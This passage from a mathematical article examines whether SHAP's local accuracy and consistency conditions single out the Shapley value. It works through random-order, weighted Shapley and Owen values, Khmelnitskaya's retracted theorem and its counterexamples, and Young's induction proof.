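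|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 23 | 17 | 3 |
| 5 | 119 | 49 | 4 |

With four or more features, different order probabilities can give the same attributions for every model. The orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 4, 3 both pass through the set {1, 2}. If we exchange what comes after that set, we get 1, 2, 4, 3 and 2, 1, 3, 4. Choosing between the first two orders with a fair coin sends the same flow along every arrow as choosing between the second two, so the attributions are identical. Each of the six two-feature sets allows one such exchange, which accounts for the difference between 23 and 17. With three features, no exchange is possible because each order is the only path through its middle arrow.

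The last column is n − 1 because multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change the result. With two features, weighted Shapley values cover every random-order value, because a rule only has to decide how to split one interaction term. With three features, some random-order values are not weighted Shapley values. For example, a coin toss could choose between the orders A, B, C and C, B, A. In every pair, each feature comes last half the time, so the weights would have to be equal. Equal weights would put B last among all three features a third of the time, but B is never last in these two orders.

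### Weber's theorem

Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, showed that the random-order values are exactly those that satisfy linearity, the null-player property, efficiency and monotonicity. Monotonicity here means that no player gets a negative share if adding players never lowers the value of a set. It applies to a single game, unlike strong monotonicity, which compares two.

Each condition has its own part in the argument:

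- Linearity makes feature i's attribution a sum of the values of all sets, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient.
- The null-player property ties the coefficients together in pairs. Let v be 1 on a nonempty set S without i and on S ∪ {i}, and 0 elsewhere. Feature i contributes nothing to any set and must get 0, so the coefficients of S and S ∪ {i} cancel. The attribution is therefore a weighted sum of i's marginal contributions, with some weights qᵢ(S).
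- Monotonicity rules out negative weights. Let v be 1 on every set that contains S and at least one more feature, and 0 elsewhere. Adding features never lowers v, and feature i's only nonzero contribution is 1, when it joins S. Its attribution is qᵢ(S), which therefore cannot be negative.
- Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to v(N) whatever the other sets are worth. The value of every other set must cancel out of the total, which happens only if the weights satisfy the flow equations. A flow that satisfies them comes from probabilities on orders.

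Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, studied voting games, in which every set of players either wins or loses, and interpreted the weights qᵢ(S) as player i's beliefs about which set it will join. The first three conditions do not require different players' beliefs to agree. For example, the Banzhaf value arises when each player considers all sets of the others equally likely. With three players, each one then expects to be first with probability 1/4. These probabilities add up to 3/4, although someone has to be first. Efficiency rules out such a mismatch and makes all the players' beliefs follow from a single set of probabilities on orders.

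Without monotonicity, some orders can have negative weights. Khmelnitskaya (1999) notes in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* that if the weights still add up to 1, the rule keeps efficiency and the null-player property, and each player's share still depends only on its own marginal contributions.

Negative weights can violate consistency. For example, with two features, the order that starts with feature 1 could have weight −1 and the order that starts with feature 2 weight 2. In the game with v(1) = v(2) = 1 and v(12) = 3, the attributions are 2 × (2, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, 0), which sum to 3 as local accuracy requires. If v(12) rises to 4, each feature's marginal contribution to the other increases, but the attributions become (5, −1), so feature 2 loses credit. In general, consistency fails whenever a flow is negative, because raising the corresponding marginal contribution lowers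 the attribution. Therefore, among linear rules with local accuracy and the null-player property, the consistent ones are exactly the random-order values.

Linearity is not one of SHAP's three properties, however, and some attributions that have all three are not averages over orders under any weights.

### Conditions that leave only weighted Shapley values

Kalai and Samet characterize the weighted Shapley values, including those with ranked classes, by adding one condition to a list close to Weber's. They call a set of players partners if no proper subset of them adds anything, whichever players outside the set are present. Latitude and longitude, for example, are partners if a model can use them only when it has both. The added condition, partnership, requires partners to divide what they jointly receive as they would divide that amount in a game of their own.

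The coin toss between A, B, C and C, B, A fails this test. Let v be 1 when all three features are known and 0 otherwise, so that A and B are partners. The rule gives A ½ and B 0. But if the same rule divided their combined ½ between A and B alone, each would get ¼.

The weighted Shapley values are exactly the allocation rules that satisfy partnership, efficiency, additivity (the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares), monotonicity and the null-player property. Kalai and Samet exclude ranked classes and leave only positive weights by strengthening monotonicity. Their stronger axiom gives every player a positive share when adding players never lowers the value and each player raises the value of at least one coalition.

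One characterization in *Parallel axiomatizations of weighted and multiweighted Shapley values, random order values* (Besner, 2019) comes closer to SHAP's own list of conditions because it doesn't use additivity. It uses only efficiency, strong monotonicity and mutual dependence. Mutual dependence, from earlier work by Nowak and Radzik, requires the attributions of two partners to have the same ratio in every game where they are partners. In SHAP's terms, the attributions that satisfy local accuracy, consistency and mutual dependence are exactly the weighted Shapley values for the features present. If we also require a feature's attribution to rise whenever one of its marginal contributions rises and none falls, only positive weights remain.

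The only change from Young's theorem is that mutual dependence, a weaker condition, replaces symmetry. Partners contribute equally to every set of the other features, so symmetry fixes the ratio of their attributions at 1:1, whereas mutual dependence allows any ratio that is the same in every game where they are partners. All the members of a set are partners in the game that is worth 1 when they are all present and 0 otherwise, so any two features must divide the interaction term of every set that contains them in the same ratio. These ratios are the weights.

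Besner (2020) later published a correction to a neighbouring result in the same paper. That result was meant to characterize all rules that divide each interaction term into non-negative shares, including rules that violate consistency. It used a version of strong monotonicity in which only one marginal contribution rises. The correction credits André Casajus with observing that this version is equivalent to the original condition, consistency. If raising one contribution never lowers the attribution, raising several in turn cannot lower it either. The one-contribution version therefore cannot characterize a class that includes inconsistent rules. The proof for weighted Shapley values does not use this version.

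Besner's paper also reports two conditions from Casajus that concern only the signs of the attributions. Both assume efficiency, additivity and the null-player property. Requiring that one partner never gets a negative attribution when the other gets a positive one leaves the weighted Shapley values. Requiring both partners' attributions to have the same sign leaves those with positive weights. The coin-toss rule violates even the weaker condition. For example, let the interaction term of A and B be −1, the term of all three features 2 and every other term 0. Then A gets −½ + 1 = ½ and B gets −½.

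None of these conditions determines the weights. Kalai and Samet say this about their own axioms and suggest taking the weights from facts outside the game, such as bargaining ability, patience or past experience. For a model's features, Fisher mentions the cost of measuring each one, and other authors take the weights from a causal graph.

Fisher also asks whether some variation of symmetry would imply a different weighting of the orders. Besner's theorem provides one for weighted Shapley values. This variation fixes the ratio in which each pair of partners must share credit, for example 1:2 for fever and swab and 1:1 for cough and fever. Together with local accuracy and consistency, it leaves only one rule, which gives the missing cough −0.038, fever 0.082 and the swab 0.837.

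## Solutions that are not averages over orders

Fisher's comment, *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, leaves open whether every attribution that satisfies the SHAP theorem's conditions is a weighted average over orders. Two features are enough to show that some are not, and in that case we can write down every solution.

### Every solution for two features

Take an input with two features, both present. Feature 1's marginal contribution is v(1) when it joins the empty set and v(12) − v(2) when it joins feature 2. The second value equals v(1) + I, where I = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) is the interaction term. Likewise, feature 2's marginal contributions are v(2) and v(2) + I.

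Under consistency, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own marginal contributions. So φ₁ depends only on v(1) and I, and φ₂ only on v(2) and I. Local accuracy requires

φ₁ + φ₂ = v(1) + v(2) + I

and we can rearrange this to put feature 1 on the left and feature 2 on the right:

φ₁ − v(1) = v(2) + I − φ₂

The left side cannot change when v(2) changes, and the right side cannot change when v(1) changes. Since the two sides are equal, neither depends on v(1) or v(2), and both must be some function of I alone. Call it h(I). Then

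φ₁ = v(1) + h(I)

φ₂ = v(2) + I − h(I)

Each feature gets its value alone, and h determines how the two of them split the interaction term.

Consistency also limits h. If feature 1's contribution to {2} rises by d and v(1) stays the same, then I rises by d and φ₁ changes by h(I + d) − h(I), which must not be negative. If instead v(1) rises by d and the contribution to {2} stays the same, then I falls by d. In that case φ₁ gains d from the term v(1) and loses h(I) − h(I − d), so this loss can be at most d. Therefore, when I rises by any amount, h must rise by at least 0 and at most that amount, which means its slope is between 0 and 1.

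No other restriction is needed. If h has a slope between 0 and 1, so does I − h(I), which makes feature 2's attribution consistent too. Any increase in a feature's two contributions combines the two kinds of change just described.

The simplest choice is linear, h(I) = pI. This is the random-order value in which feature 1 comes last with probability p. The Shapley value is the case p = ½, the only choice of h that satisfies symmetry. For two features, the number p is therefore enough to specify a random-order value, but specifying a solution of the SHAP theorem requires the whole function h.

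The slope of h at a given point is the share of the next small slice of the interaction term that goes to feature 1. Under a random-order value, feature 1 gets the same share of every slice, like a flat income tax. Consistency also allows the share to differ from slice to slice, like tax brackets, as long as it is always between 0 and 100%.

### Different splits for positive and negative interactions

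Let h(I) = max(I, 0). Its slope is 0 for negative I and 1 for positive I, so it meets the condition. Feature 1 receives the whole interaction term when it is positive, and feature 2 receives it when it is negative.

The table applies this rule to two games in which v(1) = v(2) = 1. In the first, v(12) = 3, so I = 1. In the second, v(12) = 1, so I = −1. The table also includes a rule from Besner that splits positive interaction terms equally but assigns one third of a negative term to feature 1 and two thirds to feature 2.

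| Rule | h(I) | Attributions when I = 1 | Attributions when I = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | I/2 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Positive terms to feature 1, negative terms to feature 2 | max(I, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Besner's rule | I/2 if I ≥ 0, I/3 if I < 0 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.67, 0.33) |

Every pair adds up to v(12), as local accuracy requires. In the middle row, feature 1 always gets the larger of its two marginal contributions, and feature 2 always gets the smaller of its two. Khmelnitskaya lists the same rule with the players swapped.

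No probability distribution over orders can produce the middle row. Feature 1 gets the whole interaction term when I = 1, so it would always have to come last. It gets none of the term when I = −1, so it could never come last.

The rule also fails linearity. Adding the two games gives v(1) = v(2) = 2 and v(12) = 4, with no interaction, so the attributions are (2, 2), but adding the attributions for the separate games gives (3, 1).

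If h(0) = 0, the slope condition keeps h(I) between 0 and I, so in any one game the attributions match those of a random-order value with p = h(I)/I. The difference from a random-order value appears only when we compare models, because p changes with the interaction term.

Casajus asked whether strong monotonicity could replace additivity and the null-player property in the two sign-based characterizations of weighted Shapley values. Besner used this rule to show that it cannot. The rule satisfies efficiency, strong monotonicity and both sign conditions, but it isn't a weighted Shapley value, because the ratio in which the features share the interaction depends on the interaction's sign.

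### Moving a constant from one feature to another

The slope condition limits how h can change, but h(0) can be any number. Besner's example adds 1 to one player's Shapley value and subtracts 1 from the other's in every game, which corresponds to h(I) = I/2 + 1. This changes neither the sum of the attributions nor the difference between a feature's attributions in two models, so local accuracy and consistency still hold.

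The results can be absurd. If a model ignores both features, its output is constant and v is 0 for every set, but this rule still gives the features 1 and −1.

Missingness doesn't rule this out, because it has no effect when both features are present. When one is absent, as in van Batenburg's example of a failed measurement, missingness gives it 0 and local accuracy gives the other all of v(N), so no constant can be added. A rule can therefore add the constant on inputs where both features are present and omit it on the rest. This doesn't violate consistency, which only compares models on the same input.

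The null-player property does rule it out. Feature 1 is a null player when v(1) = 0 and I = 0, so its attribution, h(0), must then be 0. In Young's theorem, symmetry is used to derive this property, as Hart (1990) points out in *Advances in Value Theory*. A null player has the same marginal contributions as in a game where every set is worth 0. In that game all the players are interchangeable and the total to share is 0, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 0.

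For any number of features, adding the null-player property to local accuracy and consistency only removes a constant from each feature's attribution. Take any rule with local accuracy and consistency, and let cᵢ be the attribution it gives feature i in the game where every set is worth 0. By local accuracy, these constants add up to 0. If we subtract cᵢ from feature i's attribution in every game, the new rule still has local accuracy and consistency, and it gives every null player 0.

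Once the constants are removed, a feature's attribution lies between its smallest and largest marginal contributions. Let m be feature i's smallest marginal contribution, and consider a game in which i adds m to every set and the other features add nothing. The others are null players and get 0, so i gets m. In the original game, i contributes at least m to every set, so by consistency it gets at least m there. The same argument with the largest contribution gives the upper bound.

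In Fisher's screening example, this gives each fact the same range as the random-order values do. To see how far SHAP's numbers could move under another rule with the same properties, a user therefore only has to look at the orders, provided that the rule gives null players 0.

### More than two features

Both constructions extend to any number of features if we reveal the remaining ones afterwards in a fixed order. With three features,

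φ₁ = v(1) + h(I)

φ₂ = v(2) + I − h(I)

φ₃ = v(123) − v(12)

where I is still the interaction term of features 1 and 2. The attributions of features 1 and 2 add up to v(12), and feature 3 brings the total to v(123). A fourth feature would get v(1234) − v(123), and so on.

Consistency carries over from the two-feature case. Features 1 and 2 keep the same attributions, which depend only on their marginal contributions to the empty set and to each other. Each later feature's attribution is its marginal contribution to one fixed set.

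In the screening example, let the fever be feature 1, the swab feature 2 and the missing cough feature 3. The fever and the swab have an interaction term of −0.07. With h(I) = max(I, 0), the fever gets 0.10, the swab 0.79 and the missing cough −0.01, the same values as if the analyst had learned the facts in the order fever, swab, cough. If the fever and the swab had reinforced each other, the attributions would have matched the order swab, fever, cough. The rule always follows a single order, which depends on the sign of the interaction.

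If we also add a constant of 0.1 to the fever's attribution and subtract it from the swab's, the fever gets 0.20 and the swab 0.69. The fever never raises the estimate by more than 0.10, whatever order we learn the facts in.

### Khmelnitskaya's theorem and its erratum

Game theorists considered this question long before SHAP existed. In the 1990 survey, Hart observed that Young's proof depends on symmetry. He suggested dropping symmetry and characterizing the other solutions that base each player's payoff on that player's own marginal contributions, such as the weighted Shapley values.

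Khmelnitskaya tried to settle this question in a 1999 paper. The central theorem concerns games with three or more players and assumes efficiency, the null-player property, marginality and monotonicity. Marginality means that a player's share depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. Monotonicity here means that a player's share does not fall if the sets containing that player become more valuable and all other sets stay the same.

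According to the theorem, the rules with these properties are exactly the random-order values. Marginality and this kind of monotonicity, which differs from Weber's, together amount to SHAP's consistency. If the theorem were true, the answer to Fisher's question would be close to yes, because with three or more features every solution would be a random-order value, possibly with constants added.

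Khmelnitskaya used the rule with the larger and the smaller contribution to show that the theorem fails for two players. She also used a constant-shift example to show that the null-player property is needed. It starts from a fixed order of n players, adds (n − 1)/n to one player's share and subtracts 1/n from everyone else's.

Ten years later, Khmelnitskaya (2009) withdrew the main result in *Erratum to* "Marginalist and efficient values for TU games". To show that none of the four properties was redundant, her 1999 paper had given, for each property, a rule that lacked it and had the others. The rule meant to lack marginality is a counterexample to the main result, because it has all four properties, including marginality, and is not a random-order value.

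Here is the example for three features. Feature 1 always comes first. The rule then mixes the orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2, giving the order 1, 2, 3 the weight

r = ½ + arctan(J)/π, where J = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) + v(1)

and the order 1, 3, 2 the remaining weight 1 − r. J measures how strongly features 2 and 3 interact once feature 1 is known. The arctangent always lies between −π/2 and π/2, so r stays between 0 and 1. It is ¼ when J = −1, ½ when J = 0 and ¾ when J = 1. The attributions are

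φ₁ = v(1)

φ₂ = v(12) − v(1) + (1 − r)J

φ₃ = v(13) − v(1) + rJ

The weight r depends on the values of four different sets, so it seems that feature 2's attribution must depend on more than its own contributions. But we can regroup J as

J = [v(123) − v(13)] − [v(12) − v(1)]

which is the difference between two of feature 2's marginal contributions. Regrouped the other way, J is [v(123) − v(12)] − [v(13) − v(1)], a difference between two of feature 3's. So each of the two features' contributions determine J, and the rule has marginality after all.

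For consistency we can reuse the two-feature result. Once feature 1 is known, features 2 and 3 divide an interaction term J between them, and feature 3 gets h(J) = rJ. The slope of this function is

½ + arctan(J)/π + J/(π(1 + J²))

The slope changes at the rate 2/(π(1 + J²)²), which is always positive, so the slope increases from near 0 when J is very negative to near 1 when J is very large and stays within the permitted range. Feature 1's attribution is a single marginal contribution, so the whole rule is consistent.

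Feature 2 receives more as J grows, even though its fraction of the interaction term, 1 − r, shrinks. When J rises from 1 to 10, the fraction drops from 0.25 to 0.032, but the amount feature 2 receives rises from 0.25 to 0.317 and keeps rising towards 1/π, about 0.318.

Weights that depend on the model usually violate consistency, and this rule satisfies it only because its weights change slowly enough. If r jumped from 0 to 1 as J passed 1, feature 2 would get the whole interaction term at J = 1 and none of it just above, even though its contribution had increased.

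In the erratum, Khmelnitskaya traces the mistake to a lemma that is correct but does not apply to these rules. The lemma considers tables with one row for each order and one column for each player, and assumes that any such table can occur if its rows all have the same total. The marginal contributions in a game produce only some of these tables. For example, player 3 makes the same contribution in the orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, because players 1 and 2 precede it in both. Players 1 and 2 must then have the same combined contribution in both rows. The proof of the lemma fills in two players' columns independently and gives the remainder to a third player, which can violate this requirement.

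A companion theorem in the 1999 paper replaces the null-player property with covariance. Covariance means that multiplying every value by the same positive number multiplies every share by that number, and that adding a fixed bonus to every set containing a player adds that bonus to the player's share. The arctangent rule is not covariant, so it does not refute this theorem. The rule with h(I) = max(I, 0) is covariant, and extending it to three features refutes both theorems. Khmelnitskaya's two-player exception becomes a counterexample when a third player joins at the end.

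### Linearity as a separate assumption

The arctangent rule has a practical defect because its attributions depend on the units of the output. In the screening example, suppose the missing cough comes first, followed by the fever and the swab in the mixed order. Then J = −0.05 and r = 0.484, and the fever gets 0.074. If the analyst records the same estimates in percentage points, J becomes −5 and r becomes 0.063, and the fever gets 5.3 points, or 0.053, instead of 0.074.

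One could require the attributions to scale with the output, a condition called homogeneity. If this applies only to positive multiples, it excludes the arctangent rule but not h(I) = max(I, 0). If it also applies to negative multiples, so that explaining −f reverses the signs of the attributions for f, then h must be a straight line through 0, and for two features only the random-order values remain.

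With three features, even this stronger homogeneity is not enough. Let I be the interaction term of features 1 and 2, and let J be their interaction once feature 3 is known. A coin toss puts feature 3 first or last, so features 1 and 2 have ½I + ½J of interaction to divide. Give feature 1 half of the median of 0, I and J, and give feature 2 the rest:

φ₁ = ½v(1) + ½[v(13) − v(3)] + ½ median(0, I, J)

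φ₂ = ½v(2) + ½[v(23) − v(3)] + ½I + ½J − ½ median(0, I, J)

φ₃ = ½v(3) + ½[v(123) − v(12)]

The rule is consistent because the median never falls when I or J rises, and never rises by more than the increase. It also satisfies local accuracy, the null-player property and homogeneity, including for negative multiples. But it is not an average over orders, because the attributions for the sum of two games are not always the sums of their attributions. The median is 0 when I = 1 and J = 0, and also when I = 0 and J = 1, but it is 1 when both are 1.

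Additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums, therefore has to come from an assumption. In Young's theorem it follows from the other conditions, a result Hart calls surprising, but the proof fails without symmetry. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes the random-order values as "exactly the family obtained by deliberately relaxing Symmetry". This is correct for the conditions that paper uses, which are Shapley's with monotonicity in place of symmetry, because they still include linearity, whereas SHAP's do not.

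Besner writes that additivity has little economic significance and quotes Casajus and Frank Huettner, who call it a rather technical condition. Additivity is easier to defend for machine-learning models, because many of them are sums. The output of a boosted ensemble, for instance, is the sum of its decision trees' outputs. If the rule is linear and the value function averages the model's output, one can explain each tree separately and add up the results. With the rule h(I) = max(I, 0), this sum could differ from the explanation of the ensemble.

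Besner replaces linearity with a condition called coalitional differential dependence. If two features are partners, both belong to a set S, and the interaction term of S changes, their shares of the change must be in a ratio that is the same in every game where they are partners, whatever the size of the change. The random-order values are exactly the attribution methods that satisfy this condition, local accuracy, consistency, and the requirement that all attributions be 0 when every set is worth 0.

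The two-feature case shows why. Features 1 and 2 are partners when v(1) = v(2) = 0. Raising I by d then increases feature 1's attribution by h(I + d) − h(I) and feature 2's by the rest of d. If the ratio between these increases never changes, h must be a straight line, and since h(0) = 0, h(I) = pI.

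## What symmetry adds and when it is reasonable to require it

Adding symmetry to local accuracy and consistency rules out every other solution described so far: the unequal averages over orders, the shifted constants, and the splits that vary with the size or sign of the interaction. Young's short proof of this shows which cases of equal treatment the result depends on.

### Unanimity games

The proof breaks a game into simple pieces called unanimity games. A unanimity game is worth 1 if every member of a particular set of players is present and 0 otherwise, and the other players make no difference. For example, the unanimity game of players 1 and 2, written u₁₂, is worth 1 for every set that contains both players and 0 for every other set.

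Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and the weight of each one is the interaction term of its set. The game with v(1) = v(2) = 1 and v(12) = 3 is u₁ + u₂ + u₁₂. Pintér's game with three features, in which each feature alone is worth 0, v(12) = 3, v(13) = 1, v(23) = 2 and v(123) = 3, is

v = 3u₁₂ + u₁₃ + 2u₂₃ − 3u₁₂₃

The weight of u₁₂₃ is negative because the terms of the three pairs add up to 6 and the full set is worth only 3.

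A player contributes nothing in the unanimity game of a set it does not belong to. If we delete such a term from the sum, all of the player's marginal contributions stay the same, so its share also stays the same by strong monotonicity. For example, deleting u₁₃ from the game above cannot change the attribution of feature 2.

### Young's induction

Young's proof in the 1982 working paper starts from a game that treats all players alike and subtracts unanimity games from it, so the proof stays within the limited class of games that the paper covers. *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom* (Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya, 2005) uses a simpler version of the induction that covers all games. Applied to the Shapley value, this version goes as follows.

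Take any rule with efficiency, strong monotonicity and symmetry, and count the terms with nonzero weight in a game.

- If there are no terms, every set is worth 0 and all players are interchangeable. By symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency the shares add up to 0, so everyone gets 0.
- If there are some terms, suppose we already know that the rule gives the Shapley value in every game with fewer terms. Consider a player who is missing from at least one term. Deleting that term gives a game with fewer terms, where the player gets the Shapley value. The deletion changes neither the player's share nor the player's Shapley value, so the two also agree in the original game.
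- The remaining players belong to every term, so we cannot delete anything for them. But we know everyone else's share, and efficiency tells us how much is left. Any set that lacks even one of these players is worth 0, which makes them interchangeable. By symmetry they split what is left equally, as they do under the Shapley value.

To find the attribution of feature 2 in Pintér's game, we can delete u₁₃ and then build up the three remaining terms from smaller games:

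| Game | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3u₁₂₃ | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 3u₁₂ − 3u₁₂₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2u₂₃ − 3u₁₂₃ | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3u₁₂ + 2u₂₃ − 3u₁₂₃ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |

In the top row, all three features split −3 equally. Adding 3u₁₂ does not affect feature 3, which keeps its −1, so features 1 and 2 must split 1 equally to bring the total to 0. Adding 2u₂₃ to the top row instead leaves feature 1 at −1, and features 2 and 3 split 0 equally. In the bottom row, feature 1 keeps the 0.5 it had without u₂₃, and feature 3 keeps the 0 it had without u₁₂. Only feature 2 appears in every term, so it gets the remaining 1.5, which is also its attribution in the original game and matches the Shapley value.

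Pintér's own proof reaches the same number by making more and more features interchangeable. Raising v(13) to 2 and v(123) to 4 leaves feature 2's marginal contributions unchanged and makes features 1 and 2 interchangeable. Then lowering v(12) to 2 and v(123) to 3 leaves feature 3's contributions unchanged and makes all three features interchangeable, so each gets 1. Feature 3 therefore also gets 1 in the game before this last change, where features 1 and 2 split the remaining 3 and get 1.5 each. Feature 2's contributions are the same in the original game, so it gets 1.5 there too.

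### What the two uses of symmetry remove

Young's induction uses symmetry in the all-zero game and again when it divides the remainder. With two features, local accuracy and consistency imply that the attributions are v(1) + h(I) and v(2) + I − h(I), where the function h sets feature 1's share of the interaction term I. Each use of symmetry removes part of the freedom to choose h.

In a game that consists only of the term I·u₁₂, the two features split I, and symmetry requires h(I) = I − h(I). Therefore h(I) = I/2 for every I, which is the Shapley value. In the all-zero game this gives h(0) = 0, so no symmetric rule can move a constant from one feature to the other.

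For a linear model whose missing features take fixed reference values, each feature adds the same amount whichever others are present, so there is no interaction to divide among them. Local accuracy and consistency already determine each attribution up to a constant. Symmetry is needed only for the all-zero game, where it makes these constants zero.

The proof never uses the direction of the inequality in strong monotonicity. Young points out that it is enough for a player's share to depend only on that player's own marginal contributions, and *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) states the theorem with either condition. Without symmetry, the direction matters because it keeps the slope of h between 0 and 1, but symmetry already forces the slope to be ½. A user who accepts symmetry can therefore derive the Shapley value from a weaker premise than consistency.

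The proof also needs less than full symmetry. The players who split the remainder contribute nothing unless all of them are present, so they are partners in Kalai and Samet's sense. The induction only requires that partners be treated equally. Anyone who accepts local accuracy and consistency but rejects the Shapley value must therefore, in some game, reject an equal split between partners, such as latitude and longitude in a model that can use them only together.

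### The corrected theorem for SHAP

Simply adding symmetry to Lundberg and Lee's list does not quite repair their theorem. Their supplement does not specify which features the condition covers, and if it covers absent features, it contradicts the other properties. Van Batenburg shows this with two features, of which feature 1 is present and feature 2 is absent. Let v(1) = v(2) = 1 and v(12) = 2. Then:

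- Missingness gives feature 2 an attribution of 0.
- The two features contribute equally, so symmetry gives feature 1 an attribution of 0 as well.
- With only feature 1 present, the prediction is 1 above the baseline, so local accuracy requires the attributions to add up to 1.

No attribution method can satisfy all three. Van Batenburg therefore restricts symmetry to present features and to what they contribute to sets of present features. The thesis restricts consistency in the same way, on the grounds that a model's behaviour on sets with absent features should not count. Young's induction proves uniqueness with either version of consistency, because deleting a term does not change what a feature outside that term contributes to any set, including those with absent features.

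In van Batenburg's corrected theorem, for a given function hₓ, exactly one explanation satisfies local accuracy, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency. It assigns 0 to absent features and Shapley values to present features, where the factorials in the Shapley formula are based on m, the number of present features.

Lundberg and Lee's printed formula uses the number of all simplified features in place of m, which is a separate error from the mismatch between its weights and its sets. In van Batenburg's case, two features are present and one is absent. Either present feature alone is worth 1, and the two together are worth 2. If we correct only the mismatch, the weights are 1/3 and 1/6, and each present feature still gets 0.5. This is because the sum leaves out the sets that contain the absent feature, which have half of the total weight. With m = 2, both weights are 1/2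 and each present feature gets 1, as local accuracy requires.

To prove the theorem, van Batenburg turns the model into a game among the present features, matches each property of the explanation to one of Young's properties, and applies Young's theorem. The proof assumes that hₓ maps different lists of features to different inputs, so every possible game corresponds to some model. This includes the simple games used in the induction, whose models nobody would train in practice.

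SHAP's usual value function averages the model's output over many inputs, whereas the theorem evaluates the model on the single input hₓ(z′). Fisher notes that these definitions do not strictly agree, and avoids the problem by stating local accuracy and consistency for the value function itself, so that Young's theorem applies directly.

### Symmetry for features in groups

Equal treatment can also apply to groups of features. Suppose that an analyst has sorted the features into groups, for instance by putting latitude and longitude together. The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, averages marginal contributions over only those orders in which the members of each group appear one after another. All such orders have equal weight. In a formula,

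φᵢ(v) = Σ [q! (m − q − 1)! / m!] × [s! (b − s − 1)! / b!] × [v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S)]

Here m is the number of groups and b is the number of features in i's group. Q consists of q whole groups other than i's own, S consists of s other members of i's group, and the sum runs over all choices of Q and S. The two fractions are Shapley weights, one for the order of the groups and one for the order within i's group.

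In Fisher's screening example, we could group the two symptoms, cough and fever, and leave the swab on its own. The swab then comes either first or last, which leaves four orders. Averaging over them gives −0.035 for the missing cough, 0.070 for the fever and 0.845 for the swab. The Shapley values are −0.033, 0.072 and 0.842.

Grouping makes a bigger difference for the model x₁x₂x₃, with all three features equal to 1 and missing features set to 0. This is the unanimity game u₁₂₃, and the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. If x₁ and x₂ form a group, the Owen value gives them 1/4 each and gives x₃ 1/2. Deep SHAP gives the same values for a network that multiplies x₁ by x₂ first. Unlike Deep SHAP, however, the Owen value is consistent if the analyst chooses the groups without looking at the model.

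The Owen value violates symmetry here, since x₁ and x₃ contribute equally and get different credit. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya nevertheless prove a uniqueness theorem for it. For any given grouping, the Owen value is the only rule with efficiency, marginality and two symmetry conditions:

- Symmetry within groups: two interchangeable players in the same group get the same share.
- Symmetry across groups: if two groups contribute equally to every collection of other whole groups, their members' shares add up to the same total.

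Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya follow Young's induction and change only how they divide the remainder. For example, they divide a unanimity game by first giving an equal total to each group with members in the game's set, then dividing that total equally among those members.

Symmetry within groups is weaker than ordinary symmetry, but symmetry across groups is an additional requirement that the Shapley value does not satisfy. In the product example, {x₁, x₂} and {x₃} are interchangeable as groups, yet the Shapley values total 2/3 for the first group and 1/3 for the second. Efficiency and marginality are thus compatible with several kinds of equal treatment, and combining them with each kind gives a different unique rule.

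The SHAP software includes a method of this type, the partition explainer. According to SHAP's documentation, it works through a hierarchy of features and "results in the Owen values from game theory". SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*, a notebook on the same website, is more precise. The explainer uses a binary tree, which splits the features into two groups, then splits each group in two, and so on down to single features. The result is a recursive Owen value, also called the Winter value. With five or more features, a binary tree always has groups within groups, so the result is not an Owen value for a single grouping. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya extend their theorem to such nested groups.

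The notebook explains about a hundred predictions of a housing model with eight features. A binary tree on eight features allows 2⁷ = 128 of the 40,320 possible orders. The method is consistent because the tree comes from clustering the data, without reference to the model. It also has local accuracy, so the SHAP library contains a counterexample to the original uniqueness theorem. Giving up symmetry reduces the computation needed for exact values, which grows only with the square of the number of features when the tree is balanced. The notebook also presents a newer coalition explainer, which accepts groups of any size. It reproduced the Shapley values when all eight features were on a single level.

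*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) uses the Owen value to explain image models, grouping regions by the objects they belong to. It describes the Owen value as preserving the Shapley value's basic axioms but reformulates symmetry as a condition on groups. This changes the axiom, because interchangeable regions in different groups can get different credit.

One uniqueness result for integrated gradients, a method that adds up a neural network's gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input, also relies on symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) shows that a set of conditions without symmetry allows averages over many paths, and that when symmetry and independence from the inputs' units are added, the straight line is the only single monotone path that qualifies.

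### Whether names should matter

A common reason for requiring symmetry is that a feature's name should not affect its credit. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) explains the axiom as a reflection of this principle, called anonymity. Symmetry and anonymity are equivalent for consistent rules, and van Batenburg proves this without using efficiency. The proof compares player i in a game with player j in the game that swaps their names, using a third game in which both players contribute what i contributes in the original. Strong monotonicity gives i the same share in the original and third games, symmetry gives i and j the same share in the third, and strong monotonicity gives j the same share in the third and renamed games. A user who accepts consistency and equal credit for equal contributions has therefore also accepted that names never affect credit, even for features that contribute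 unequally.

Fisher replies that names refer to things, and that an analyst may know something relevant about those things, for example that doctors do the physical exam before the X-ray.

A rule can use such knowledge without giving names any influence if it takes the knowledge as a separate input. The Owen value takes a game and a grouping, and a weighted Shapley value takes a game and a list of weights. If we swap two features' names everywhere, in the game and in the extra input, their attributions swap and nothing else changes. Like the Shapley value, these rules do not depend on names, but they use information that the value function does not contain. The argument from names therefore supports symmetry only with the further premise that the value function contains everything that should affect the attributions.

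### Equal treatment as a default

If an analyst knows nothing about the features beyond the value function, any unequal weights would be arbitrary. Fisher accepts equal weights as a reasonable default in some situations, such as debugging a model, where it helps to compare several kinds of explanation.

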